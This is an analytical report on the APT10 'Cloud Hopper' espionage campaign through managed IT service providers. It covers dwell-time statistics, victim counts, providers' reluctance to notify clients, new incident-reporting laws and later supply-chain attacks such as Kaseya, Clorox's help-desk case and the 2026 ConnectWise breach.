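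The split also made it harder to say who should answer for the earlier intrusions. In December 2018 HPE told Reuters that it could not comment on the details in the indictment and that its managed services business had moved to DXC. DXC declined to comment. In June 2019 a DXC spokesman told Stubbs and colleagues that "since the inception" of the company neither it nor any customer whose systems it controlled had experienced "a material impact" from APT10. That statement does not cover anything before April 2017. In corporate disclosure, "material" normally means important enough to matter to an investor, so intruders can spend months in a network and take a good deal from it without having a material impact. According to Barry and Volz, HPE used similar wording in its filings from the time of the split, stating that no "security breaches" had resulted in material losses.

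### The counter-operation of early 2017

By early 2017 security firms, infected providers and dozens of victims had begun to work together. Some providers had at first resisted sharing information but gave way under pressure from Western governments, according to several of Barry and Volz's sources. The group planned to cut off the hackers before they could react.

To keep APT10 from suspecting anything, investigators put fake entries in the calendars on victims' systems showing that the IT executives would be out of town for a weekend. They evidently expected the hackers to be reading those calendars. Then, outside the hackers' usual working hours, they shut down the compromised accounts and isolated the infected servers. Investigators had noticed that APT10 kept Chinese office hours, which helped them attribute the campaign and now let them act when its operators were least likely to be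 at their keyboards.

The operation had some success but did not stop APT10, which soon came back. The investigators said it was going after new victims, including financial services companies, which suggests that it had lost at least some of its old access and had to start again elsewhere. It still had its staff and software, and the investigators could do nothing about either. The operation also missed some victims or failed to keep the group out of their networks. In Australia, the intruder was still moving between the construction company's machines in May 2017.

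IBM was one of the new targets. Little is known about what happened there, partly because the hackers had become better at hiding and now sent their traffic through several layers of anonymous servers. Reuters reported that IBM was investigating an attack as late as the summer of 2018, and that it dealt with some infections by replacing hard drives and reinstalling operating systems. Replacing a drive is slower and more expensive than deleting the malware, but it removes everything hidden on the old drive, including programs the investigators never identified. It doesn't prevent attackers from logging back in with stolen passwords. IBM said it had no evidence that the group had compromised sensitive company or client data.

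US officials and security firms saw APT10's activity fall during 2019. But Barry and Volz reviewed data from the security firm SecurityScorecard showing that thousands of internet addresses around the world were still connecting to the group's network between April and mid-November that year. An internet address is not the same as a victim, and some of the machines may have carried old malware that nobody was using any more. Kris McConkey of PwC said of the group, "They haven't disappeared."

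### Comparison with published dwell times

The security company Mandiant publishes the best-known figures on dwell time. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report*, which covers the company's investigations in 2025, gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access to a network, averaged 393 days. The Cloud Hopper ranges in the table are wide because the published accounts give only the month or year of discovery.

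| Intrusions | What the figure measures | Days |
|---|---|---|
| All that Mandiant investigated in 2025 | Median dwell time | 14 |
| Espionage cases among them | Median dwell time | 122 |
| Cases involving BRICKSTORM | Average dwell time | 393 |
| The Australian construction company | Earliest evidence (19 September 2016) to first warning (March 2017) | 163 to 193 |
| Hewlett Packard | Earliest known infection (January 2010) to discovery (2012) | About 700 to 1,100 |

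The Australian case lasted somewhat longer than a typical espionage case today. Hewlett Packard's first known infections went unnoticed for roughly two to three times as long as the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, though the case is famous partly because it was so bad.

The 14-day median is a poor guide to how long spies stay hidden, because it includes ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand money. These attackers have to reveal themselves to get paid, and in 44 per cent of the ransomware cases they notified the victim themselves. Espionage groups have no reason to reveal themselves. BRICKSTORM's users hide it on network appliances that cannot run ordinary security software. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that it routinely survives both restarts and clean-ups there. These appliances serve much the same purpose as the obscure support machines in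 Cloud Hopper.

Even the espionage figure leaves out the intrusions that matter most, because dwell time can be measured only after an intrusion is discovered. Suppose ten intrusions begin in the same year. Investigators find six of them, after 3, 5, 10, 18, 30 and 120 days, so the median dwell time is 14 days. The other four go unnoticed for years. Counting them would raise the median to 75 days, halfway between 30 and 120. Nobody knows what share of real intrusions go undetected. Luke Dembosky, a former US Justice Department official who now works with companies that such groups have attacked, told Barry and Volz that he would be shocked if there were not dozens of companies that had no idea APT10 was, or had been, in their networks.

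The dwell times reported for discovered intrusions can also be too short. Investigators date an entry from the oldest trace they can find, and many companies delete their logs after 90 days. In a BRICKSTORM intrusion of average length, such a company would have deleted the logs for the first 303 days by the time it noticed the intruder. Other evidence, such as the date on a file, may fill the gap, but Mandiant found that sophisticated intruders clear logs and disguise changes to files. In the Hewlett Packard case, January 2010 is only the earliest date the experts could establish.

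Similarly, a rise in the median dwell time can be a good sign, because published dwell times go up when defenders get better at finding old intrusions. Mandiant attributes the increase from 11 to 14 days largely to the number of long cases it handled involving espionage or North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs. Some of the increase may reflect more patient attackers, but companies also detected 52 per cent of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43 per cent in 2024.

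## What was stolen, and why clients were told late

Nobody has published a full list of the companies APT10 stole from through their providers, or of what it took. Many of the victims don't know what was taken. The US Department of Justice alleges that the group usually deleted the stolen files from the compromised computers, which hid what it had taken. Presumably it deleted only the copies it had prepared for removal, since missing originals would have attracted attention. Clients also relied on their providers to tell them about intrusions, and some providers told them very little.

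### Counting the victims

Published counts range from 14 companies to hundreds because they measure different things. The table compares the indictment with the two main news investigations, one by Stubbs, Menn and Bing for Reuters and the other by Barry and Volz for the Wall Street Journal.

| Source | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Justice | At least 14 companies | Victims of the MSP campaign, listed by industry and not by name |
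| US Department of Justice | At least 12 countries | Where those victims were |
| Stubbs and colleagues | 8 providers | Providers that the hackers compromised |
| Stubbs and colleagues | More than a dozen clients | Victims that the hackers reached through providers |
| Barry and Volz | At least a dozen providers | Providers that the hackers breached |
| Barry and Volz | Scores of companies | Companies that lost data |
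| Barry and Volz | Hundreds of firms | Firms that had relationships with breached providers |

The figure of hundreds counts clients that were exposed, which doesn't mean that the hackers got into all of their systems. Computing, a British trade magazine, missed this distinction when it summarised the Journal's findings and called six clients "compromised": Rio Tinto, Philips, American Airlines, Deutsche Bank, Allianz and GlaxoSmithKline. Barry and Volz had introduced the six only as firms with relationships to breached providers, though they did report that the hackers had got into systems holding Rio Tinto's prospecting secrets and Philips's medical research. American Airlines and Allianz said they had found no evidence of a compromise, and Deutsche Bank and GlaxoSmithKline declined to comment.

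The number of exposed firms is uncertain. Stubbs and colleagues write that HPE alone had hundreds of customers, while Barry and Volz write that its enterprise cloud service handled sensitive data for thousands of companies. They may have been counting different services. According to Reuters, it is impossible to say how many of these customers the hackers entered.

The counts of providers are closer together. Reuters named HPE, IBM, Fujitsu, Tata Consultancy Services, NTT Data, Dimension Data, Computer Sciences Corporation and DXC, and reported that the campaign had affected five of the world's ten biggest technology service providers. Two of these names overlap, since Computer Sciences Corporation became part of DXC. The Journal added CGI, a large Canadian provider, and Tieto, a Finnish one. That makes ten names, so at least two of the Journal's dozen have not been named.

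The indictment's figures are minimums and may come largely from one provider. Prosecutors list the 12 countries when describing the clients of an unnamed MSP with offices in the New York area, then give the same total for the whole campaign. HPE had codenamed investigations for clients from four of these countries: the mining company Vale (Brazil), the industrial group Valmet (Finland), Ericsson and the manufacturer SKF (Sweden), and the agricultural firm Syngenta (Switzerland). The unnamed provider may therefore be HPE, though the list of countries would also fit other global providers.

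The figure of "more than 45 technology companies", which some accounts give as the number of Cloud Hopper's victims, belongs to the Technology Theft Campaign, the group's direct attacks from about 2006 onwards. It includes US government agencies, so fewer than 45 of the victims may have been companies. The two campaigns are easy to confuse because the headline of the announcement from the U.S. Attorney’s Office for the Southern District of New York mentions both, referring to thefts from "Managed Service Providers and More Than 45 Technology Companies". The number 12 also appears in descriptions of both campaigns, since the earlier victims were in at least 12 American states and the providers' clients were in at least 12 countries.

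Two other figures are often cited with Cloud Hopper, but US prosecutors do not attribute either to the thefts through providers. The "hundreds of gigabytes" of stolen data in the indictment come from the earlier campaign, and prosecutors give no volume for the thefts through providers. They also allege that APT10 compromised more than 40 computers to steal US Navy data, including the names, Social Security numbers and salaries of more than 100,000 personnel. The US Department of Justice lists this theft separately from both campaigns and does not say how the group got in.

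### What happened to individual clients

Most of what is public about individual clients comes from internal HPE documents and anonymous sources. The clients have either said nothing or replied carefully.

**Ericsson** is the best-documented client. According to Stubbs and colleagues, the company could not always tell what data the hackers wanted. Sometimes they seemed to be after project management information, such as schedules. Another time they were interested in product manuals, some of which were already public. Huawei, a Chinese company, competes with Ericsson in 5G network equipment, and a competitor could learn a good deal from Ericsson's schedules, but there is no public evidence that Huawei received anything.

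Ericsson does not comment on specific incidents. Its spokesman said the company had found no evidence that anyone had used its infrastructure in a successful attack on a customer. That statement covers whether the hackers went on from Ericsson to the phone companies it supplies, but not what they took from Ericsson itself.

Sabre runs booking systems for tens of thousands of hotels and works with hundreds of airlines. Investigators feared that hackers with deep access could follow the movements of executives and American officials, then approach them in person or try to plant tracking tools on their devices. It is unknown whether the hackers ever had such access. *Western technology firms targeted by Chinese threat actors* (2019), a memo from CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, nevertheless states as fact that China "was able to track" where such people were travelling.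 The memo relies on public reporting, and the Reuters article it summarises described only what a thorough penetration could have exposed.

Investigators saw data leaving the HP machines that served Sabre, and two former HPE employees told Stubbs and colleagues that the breach was long-running and intractable. Sabre had disclosed an incident in 2015, on the servers of a third party it did not name. It maintains that no traveller data was lost, including payment card details and other personal information, but declined to say whether the hackers had obtained anything else.

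**Huntington Ingalls Industries** is the largest builder of ships for the US military. In early 2017, two sources said, HPE analysts saw computers at one of its subsidiaries connecting to a foreign server that APT10 controlled. At a private briefing, Huntington Ingalls executives worried that the hackers could have reached data from the shipyard in Newport News, Virginia, where the company builds nuclear-powered submarines. The connection is good evidence that the subsidiary was compromised, but it doesn't show that the hackers reached the shipyard's data, and it isn't clear that they stole anything. The company said it was "confident that there was no breach of any HII data" through HPE or DXC.

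Hackers reached the mining company **Rio Tinto** in 2013 as a kind of test case. They came in through CGI, according to two people who spoke to Barry and Volz. It is unknown what the hackers took. To explain why prospecting data might be valuable, one investigator suggested that someone could use it to buy land where a mining company plans to dig, but did not claim that anyone had done so. Rio Tinto declined to comment and CGI did not respond.

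Other clients gave more detail. SKF confirmed that it knew of a breach connected with the attack on HPE, and said its investigations had not found that the hackers accessed commercially sensitive information. Philips said it had dealt with the attempts against it and that HPE's services had not involved patient data. Like Sabre's reply, this one is about personal data, which many breach laws cover. The Philips statement does not mention designs, prices or research plans, which an industrial spy would want and which those laws mostly don't cover.

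A company that "found no evidence" of theft may have had little evidence to search. At Ericsson, the intruders had altered logs and deleted files. But missing logs are not proof of theft, and some of these companies may have lost very little. Robert Hannigan, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told Reuters (2019) that the attacks had had "a devastating impact". He had access to secret intelligence for part of this period, but he was working for a cybersecurity firm when he made the comment. The reporters could not establish the full extent of the damage. Several investigators told Barry and Volz that the stolen commercial data did not appear to be for sale on criminal markets. That would fit a state collecting it for its own use, but how anyone has used it is still mostly unknown.

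### Why providers kept clients in the dark

In 2015, HPE told American Airlines about a cybersecurity incident, the earliest client warning for which either news investigation gives a date. Hewlett Packard had first found malicious code three years earlier, but it may not have delayed warning the airline for all that time, since the hackers may have entered the airline's part of the network later. But people familiar with the matter told the Journal, Fox Business's source, that HPE did not always tell clients how serious the problem was.

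Stubbs and colleagues concluded from records and interviews that providers withheld information from hacked clients because they worried about legal liability and bad publicity. A provider that admits to a breach may lose the contract and give the client grounds to sue, while the client gets most of the benefit of an early warning. A provider that says nothing has a fair chance of not being found out, because the intrusion looks to the client like the provider's ordinary work.

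Providers probably stayed silent partly because they did not know which clients the intruder had reached from a machine that served several of them. A provider in that position can warn all of those clients and alarm some unnecessarily, or it can wait for proof about each one and leave the others exposed for months. A provider that fears lawsuits will be tempted to wait.

In Sabre's case, though, former employees described a deliberate choice. They told Stubbs and colleagues that HP's management had only grudgingly given its own defenders the access they needed to investigate and had cautioned them against telling Sabre everything. "Limiting knowledge to the customer was key," one said. This account rests on the recollections of two anonymous people, and HPE responded only that the security of customer data was always its top priority. If the former employees are right, the limits on access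 would also have left investigators with less to tell Sabre.

HPE also restricted what its employees could tell each other. In a 2016 memo about an investigation codenamed White Wolf, one of its legal offices described confidentiality as "critical" and forbade staff to share any information about the project outside it, including its effect on HPE. The office called the matter sensitive but did not explain why. Other providers had similar rules, and their security staff often could not discuss an intrusion even with colleagues outside the inquiry.

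Some of this secrecy was reasonable. The hackers were reportedly watching HPE's incident response team, so HPE had reason to keep the team's plans off company email. But that is a poor reason to leave a client uninformed for long, because a provider can brief the client's security chief in person. HPE did hold a private briefing for Huntington Ingalls.

Barry and Volz describe HPE also giving clients mistaken all-clears. These look more like a failure of detection than of honesty, but they may have hurt clients more than silence would have. A client that might otherwise have kept watching its provider's accounts is likely to stop after an all-clear.

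Stubbs and colleagues found that much of the campaign stayed out of public view because companies that had been hacked urged secrecy. Kris McConkey of PwC would not name clients or providers to the Journal because he had signed nondisclosure agreements. Each client had an understandable interest in keeping its own breach private, but that secrecy left the provider's other clients without a warning.

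### What governments could do at the time

US officials knew about some of the intrusions and warned the providers. Jeanette Manfra, a senior cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security, said the providers did not always pass the warnings on. "We asked them to notify their customers," she told Stubbs and colleagues. "We can't force their hand." To notify the clients itself, the department would have needed to know who they were, and the providers held the customer lists.

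Investigators inside and outside government told Barry and Volz that many of the big providers had tried to stonewall clients. One investigator compared getting answers to "trying to pin down quicksand". Homeland Security officials were so frustrated that by late 2019 they were rewriting federal contracts to make providers comply with future investigations.

HPE rejects this account of its own conduct. Its spokesman, Adam Bauer, said the company strongly disputed any allegation that it was "anything less than fully cooperative with government authorities from the outset", and called the suggestion "patently false". No public record settles the matter. However, Bauer's statement is about the authorities, and a company can cooperate fully with the FBI while telling its customers little. He also said HPE had worked diligently for its customers, but that doesn't rule out having told them little.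 IBM said it had worked individually with clients "who have expressed concerns", which would not include clients who had never heard of an intrusion.

### What the law requires now

Governments have since written rules that would make it illegal for providers to stay silent in some of these cases, though as of early December 2026 the British and American rules are not yet in effect. The rules differ in whether the provider must tell the client or only the authorities.

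| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Report to authorities | Notice to clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 directive | In force since January 2023, through national laws | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notification within 72 | Yes, where appropriate, if the incident is likely to affect the service |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Still before Parliament | First notification within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 | Yes, to customers the incident has probably harmed |
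| US: Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Passed in 2022, final rule awaiting White House approval on 10 November | Within 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment | Not part of the planned reporting duty |

The EU's NIS2 directive explicitly covers managed service providers. Article 23 requires them to report significant incidents to a national authority or incident response team and, "where appropriate", to tell the recipients of their services about incidents likely to harm the provision of those services. The duty to tell clients is poorly suited to espionage, because a spy who copies a client's files does not interrupt its service, and a provider could argue that it has nothing to announce. The article also requires providers to tell clients who may be affected by a significant threat what they can do to protect themselves. The details vary by country because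 the directive takes effect through national laws, many of which were late.

The British legislation has a clearer duty to clients. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* began in the House of Commons in the 2024–26 session and carried over into the next. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to take up the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). If the Bill passes, a managed service provider will have 24 hours from becoming aware of a qualifying incident to send a basic notification, and 72 hours to send a fuller report. Both will go to the Information Commissioner, which regulates these providers, and to the National Cyber Security Centre. The provider must then work out which customers the incident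 has probably harmed, give them the relevant details and keep them informed as it develops.

The Bill also covers significant incidents that compromise a system's security without disrupting service. Most of the Cloud Hopper intrusions were of this kind. If such a law had applied to HP in 2015, the company would probably have had to report that data was leaving Sabre's machines, even though Sabre's bookings were working normally, and then tell Sabre.

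It would not have solved every problem. The 24 hours start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and Hewlett Packard was unaware of its first known intruders for about two years. The provider also decides which customers have probably been harmed. If it gives its investigators as little access as HP's management allegedly did, it may honestly conclude that it cannot identify any. Customers hear only after the full report has gone to the regulator, so they could learn of the incident several days after the provider does. That delay is short compared with those in Cloud Hopper, but an intruder could still copy a lot of data in that time.

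American law is further from requiring anything similar. After a series of major attacks, Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022 to replace voluntary reporting with a mandatory system, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA, which has to write the detailed rule, missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of September 2026. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else, much as it was in Manfra's time.

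Once in effect, the rule will require the critical infrastructure organisations it covers to report a qualifying incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. A provider's clients would benefit only indirectly. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, says the agency uses incident reports to "warn potential targets", so the government might warn a client itself. To do that, CISA would have to know who the provider's clients are and act quickly. During Cloud Hopper, officials mostly had to ask the providers to contact their clients.

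The US government is closer to securing prompt notice for itself. In October 2026 officials had nearly finished rules for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified federal information. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) says the rules will require contractors to report breaches within 72 hours. As the client, the government can make reporting a condition of doing business, whereas a private company generally has to negotiate the same promise in its contract with a provider.

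A client that receives a warning still has to decide whether to believe it, because genuine and fraudulent notices often make the same requests, such as changing a password or checking an account. In a survey for Exclaimer, which sells email products and so has a commercial interest in the subject, 46 per cent of British adults said they had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Business Quarter reports the company's sensible advice to agree on a trusted channel before anything goes wrong and to give recipients an independent way to check a warning. After an intrusion like the one at HPE, that channel should not run through the provider's email, because the intruders may be reading it and could use it to send false warnings.

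## Later intrusions through IT service providers

Attackers kept breaking into service providers after Cloud Hopper became public. Hackers linked to China and Russia have done so to spy, and criminals for ransom. Their methods of gaining access have changed, though. APT10 relied mostly on administrators' passwords, while several later groups stole the keys that programs use to log in to each other, and some criminals telephoned a help desk and asked for a password.

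### Other groups take up the method

In 2018 Visma, a Norwegian company that sells business software and IT services, found intruders in its network. They had got in with a stolen login, according to *China hacked Norway's Visma to steal client secrets*, a February 2019 Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News. A Visma manager told Reuters that the company had clients "which are very interesting for nation states", but would not name them.

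The story drew on *APT10 Targeted Norwegian MSP and US Companies in Sustained Campaign*, a report that the threat intelligence firm Recorded Future wrote with the security company Rapid7. The report blamed APT10, but other researchers soon disputed this. Secureworks' *BRONZE VINEWOOD Targets Supply Chains* (2019) calls it a misattribution and assigns the intrusion to APT31, another Chinese group. According to Duo's *APT Groups Moving Down the Supply Chain*, a Microsoft analyst also linked the intrusion to APT31, based on the attackers' control servers. CyberScoop's *Right country, wrong group?* reports that Kris McConkey, whose team at PwC had uncovered Cloud Hopper, also said the report had named the wrong group.

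Recorded Future did not plan to amend the report. Priscilla Moriuchi, a director at the company, told CyberScoop that the two groups worked so similarly that they could be parts of the same Chinese state organisation. US prosecutors have tied both to the Ministry of State Security, but to different branches. They linked APT10 to the Tianjin branch, and an indictment of March 2024 linked APT31 to the Hubei branch. APT31 therefore probably carried out the Visma intrusion. This makes the intrusion poor evidence about APT10 but better evidence that the method had spread, since a second group was using it within about a year of the Cloud Hopper report.

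Visma fared much better than Hewlett Packard. Its security staff noticed the intruders copying data out and then prepared for a second wave, which the company believes was the real purpose of the attack. Visma says it kept client data safe. This account is Visma's own, from a customer story that Recorded Future published to promote its services. But McConkey credited Visma for letting the investigators name it, and few of the Cloud Hopper providers had been that open.

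Microsoft (2021) reported in October that Nobelium, its name for a group of Russian hackers, had been targeting companies that resell and manage cloud services. A reseller often keeps administrator rights over the accounts it sets up for customers, so it can offer hackers the same kind of route into its customers' systems as an MSP. In a different supply-chain attack in 2020, Nobelium had hidden malware in software from SolarWinds, a Texas company, and infected as many as 18,000 of its customers (Tarabay, 2021).

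Between May and October 2021, Microsoft warned more than 140 resellers and service providers that Nobelium had targeted them, and it believed the group had got into as many as 14. It did not say how many clients those 14 had. In a wider count, Microsoft told 609 customers that Nobelium had attacked them 22,868 times between 1 July and 19 October, with a success rate in the "low single digits". Even a 1 per cent success rate would mean about 229 successful attacks, though many of them may have involved the same few customers.

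Attackers may also have turned to providers because organisations were improving their own security. Paul Chichester of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave this explanation in the Lincoln Daily News story.

### Keys in place of passwords

Silk Typhoon is Microsoft's current name for Hafnium, the Chinese group in the case against Xu Zewei. The group became known for exploiting previously unknown flaws in equipment at the edge of its victims' networks. It has since moved to targeting remote management tools and cloud applications, according to H-ISAC's *Microsoft Releases New Report on Silk Typhoon’s Evolving TTPs* (2025), a bulletin for the health sector. APT10 made a similar change about a decade earlier, when it moved from attacking its targets directly to attacking their service providers.

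Microsoft's report of March 2025 describes the group stealing credentials and API keys. An API key is a string of characters that one program presents to another to gain access, usually without needing a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. CPO Magazine's *Microsoft Warns About Chinese Hackers Silk Typhoon Using IT Supply Chain Attacks* reports that the keys were stolen from providers of cloud applications, companies that manage cloud data, and companies that look after other firms' most powerful passwords. The group used the keys to reach those companies' customers. Its victims included American state and local governments and technology companies, and it wanted information on US government policy and law enforcement, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Warns of Chinese Hackers Spying on Cloud Technology* (2025). WA SOC's *Microsoft Silk Typhoon Threat Intelligence*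 (2025), an advisory from the government of Western Australia, also lists MSPs themselves among the group's targets.

In an attack in October 2026, intruders obtained the credential for Cloud Backup, a program that copies the email and files that clients keep in Microsoft 365. Its maker, ConnectWise, is an American company that sells software to MSPs. Zorz (2026) explains in *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* that an administrator at each client gives the program broad permissions, after which it can read and write data without anyone signing in. According to Huntress, a security company that monitors small and medium-sized businesses, the credential worked at every organisation that had granted those permissions.

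- 11 to 14 October: The attackers try to guess passwords at several organisations, with no success. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, gives Microsoft's count of more than 151,000 failed logins to 327 accounts.
- 15 October, 06:13 to 08:34 UTC: Using the stolen credential, they log in to one client after another. Huntress confirms unauthorised access at 162 or more.
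- 17 October: ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup and two connected services.
- 21 October: Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group it describes as aligned with the Chinese state.
- 28 October: Cloud Backup is running again.

Microsoft says the attackers reached more than 2,250 tenants. A tenant is one organisation's separate area within Microsoft 365. Microsoft did not say how many were compromised, and Huntress sees only the organisations it monitors, so the true number is probably between 162 and 2,250. Microsoft also gives a rate of 2,900 login attempts a minute, at which the attackers would have tried all 2,250 tenants in under a minute. But Huntress saw logins a few seconds apart over 141 minutes, which is consistent with trying 2,250 tenants at an even rate of one every 3.8 seconds. The higher rate matches the peak of the password guessing in the days before.

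Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) emphasises the attackers' use of AI. ARTEX is a freely available tool in which AI agents carry out an intrusion with little human help. Huntress thought the logins came from an automated script working through a list, which would not require AI. The agents probably made more difference after the logins. At some clients they explored the account, changed who held privileged roles and added their own credentials. In several attacks, Storm-0940 gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, according to Greig's *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026).

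The public evidence for the attribution is thin. Greig reports that Microsoft based it on internet addresses that ConnectWise had published and Microsoft had also seen in its own investigations. The address Huntress saw belonged to a hosting company, which rents to many customers, and Microsoft says several groups use ARTEX. However, someone had used the same address to guess passwords at four law firms on the two days before the attack, so one party was probably behind both.

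ConnectWise could not tell clients whether the attackers had entered their accounts. Its chief technology officer, David Raissipour, explained in *ConnectWise CTO* (Kovar, 2026) that someone posing as the backup program can connect straight to Microsoft, so the traffic never passes through ConnectWise. ConnectWise therefore never had the kind of evidence that some providers in Cloud Hopper withheld. The law on notifying clients would not help much in such a case, because the supplier can only warn everyone who uses the product.

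The clients' own records were also hard to interpret, because in about 50 of the organisations that Huntress monitors, other ConnectWise programs had given themselves administrator roles. Huntress thought ConnectWise's automation had probably done this, but ConnectWise had not confirmed it by 19 October. Clients also could not rely on ConnectWise replacing the stolen credential to keep the attackers out, because any credentials the attackers had added to a client's account would still work. The intruder at the Australian construction company had gained similarly lasting access by copying the company's own passwords, but took about two months to do it.

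In November ConnectWise investigated another set of intrusions, this time through ScreenConnect, its remote-access tool. Greig (2026) reports in *ConnectWise investigates ScreenConnect breaches after reports of incidents at nearly 50 organizations* that the company traced them to an independent developer's add-on, which could run commands on remote machines. About 400 ConnectWise partners had installed an add-on of this type. A client of such a partner depends on its provider, the maker of the provider's tool and the add-on's developer, whom the client has probably never heard of.

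### Ransom through a provider's tools

On 2 July 2021 criminals affiliated with the REvil ransomware gang attacked MSPs and their clients at the same time through Kaseya VSA, remote management software that MSPs used to install programs on clients' computers. The attackers found flaws that let them control VSA servers without logging in, then had the servers install ransomware just as an MSP would install an update. In an incident report quoted by TechTarget, Kaseya said it had found no sign that anyone had altered the program's code and that the attackers had only used its "standard VSA product functionality".

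Kaseya learned of a possible attack at about 2 p.m. that day from people inside and outside the company. In its statement of 5 July, it says it acted within an hour, and Kaseya (2021) claims that this saved thousands of businesses. The company shut down its own hosted servers and told customers to shut down theirs, according to CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*. The Record's *Kaseya* reports that the attack affected fewer than 60 of the company's direct customers and fewer than 1,500 downstream businesses, though its headline mistakenly gives "more than 1,500". If both numbers are close to the limits, each direct customer exposed about 25 others on average.

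Any of these businesses might pay if it needed its computers, so the criminals did not have to choose among them or work out what information each one held.

### Deceiving the help desk

Many companies pay an outside firm to run the help desk that employees call when they can't log in. The help desk staff can reset passwords, so an attacker who persuades one of them to do so doesn't need to break into the firm.

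Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, says it was hacked in August 2023 through its IT provider Cognizant, which had run its help desk since 2013. Clorox alleges that a criminal posing as an employee called twice in one day, and that the help desk staff gave out passwords and reset the second login check. Clorox's rules required the staff to verify callers through an internal system called MyID, according to *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (Today's General Counsel). *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (Insurance Journal, 2025) quotes a partial transcript from the lawsuit in which the caller complains of having no password and the agent answers, "So let me provide the password to you OK?"

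Clorox is seeking $380 million from Cognizant, including $49 million for repairing the damage, with most of the rest for lost business, according to SecurityWeek's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380 Million Over 2023 Hack*. Cognizant blames Clorox's "inept internal cybersecurity system" for failing to limit the attack. It says Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity, according to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*.

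Cognizant's argument about the size of the damage is reasonable, because a well-defended network should be able to withstand the theft of an employee's password. Its argument about the contract is weaker, because checking who is calling is an ordinary part of running a help desk, whoever manages the client's security. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the suit continue. The ruling does not decide whether the allegations are true.

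Marks and Spencer, a British retailer, suffered a ransomware attack in April 2025 that it expected to reduce its operating profit by about £300 million. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee in July that the attackers had used "sophisticated impersonation" and that a third party was involved. Suspicion fell on Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which ran the retailer's help desk and is one of the providers Reuters named in Cloud Hopper. TCS said it had found no compromise of its own systems or users. The two statements could both be true, since an impostor can trick an employee into resetting a password without compromising the employee's account or system. The retailer has since moved its help desk to another supplier, but TCS says the tender began before the attack.

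An attacker who deceives a provider's help desk gains less than one who breaks into the provider itself. One call yields an account at one client, and the attacker has to deceive someone again to enter a second. But the call leaves no malware or strange login for the provider's security team to find. The best evidence is the recording of the call, but perhaps no one will listen to it until the attacker has done damage.

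### Why some intrusions become public and others don't

| Case | Attackers | Access they used | Clients reached | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visma, 2018 | Probably APT31 (China) | A stolen login to the provider | None, according to Visma | Until the intruders began copying data out | Visma noticed the copying |
| Cloud resellers, 2021 | Nobelium (Russia) | Resellers' access to customers' accounts | No figure; up to 14 providers breached | At least May to October | Microsoft observed it |
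| Kaseya, 2021 | REvil affiliate (criminal) | Flaws in remote management software | Fewer than 1,500 | Found the same day | Reports from inside and outside Kaseya |
| Clorox, 2023 | Criminals | Passwords from a help desk, allegedly | 1 | Found the same month | Clorox reported an incident |
| Silk Typhoon, from late 2024 | Chinese state-linked group | Stolen keys and credentials | No figure | No figure | Microsoft observed it |
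| ConnectWise, 2026 | Storm-0940 (aligned with China) | A backup program's credential | At least 162 | About two hours of logins, with a shutdown two days later | Microsoft and other security companies raised the alarm |

A spy can keep collecting new documents until the victim notices the intrusion and changes its passwords and perhaps its plans. An extortionist usually loses access soon after demanding a ransom, when the victim shuts down its systems and calls in investigators. Extortionists may hide for days or weeks beforehand while they steal files or look for backups, but they gain from hitting as many clients as possible at once, as in the Kaseya attack. A spy who does the same is more likely to be noticed.

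Spies do not always try to hide a break-in. Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 failed logins in four days and then used the stolen credential on client after client, a pattern that security companies noticed quickly. It may have judged that its automated agents could copy data or add new credentials before anyone reacted. If so, automation makes hiding less important during the break-in, but the group would still need to hide any access it wanted to keep.

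Extortion makes up a larger share of publicly known intrusions than of actual ones, because extortionists have to reveal themselves to their victims. Suppose attackers break into 20 providers in a year, ten for ransom and ten to spy. All ten ransom attacks become public because clients' computers stop working, but investigators find and publish only three of the espionage cases. Anyone counting news reports would conclude that 77 per cent of the attacks were for ransom, when the real share was half. The real bias could be smaller, since some victims pay quietly, or much larger, if more spies go unnoticed than in this example.

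The espionage cases that become public are not typical either. In three of the four in the table, Microsoft saw the attackers because they were using accounts on its own services, where it can compare activity across thousands of organisations. PwC uncovered Cloud Hopper in a similar way, by recognising the same pattern at several clients. An intruder who moves between a provider's own servers and a few clients' networks may never be seen by anyone able to make that comparison. Visma's staff caught their intruders without it, but early enough that there was little to hide from clients.

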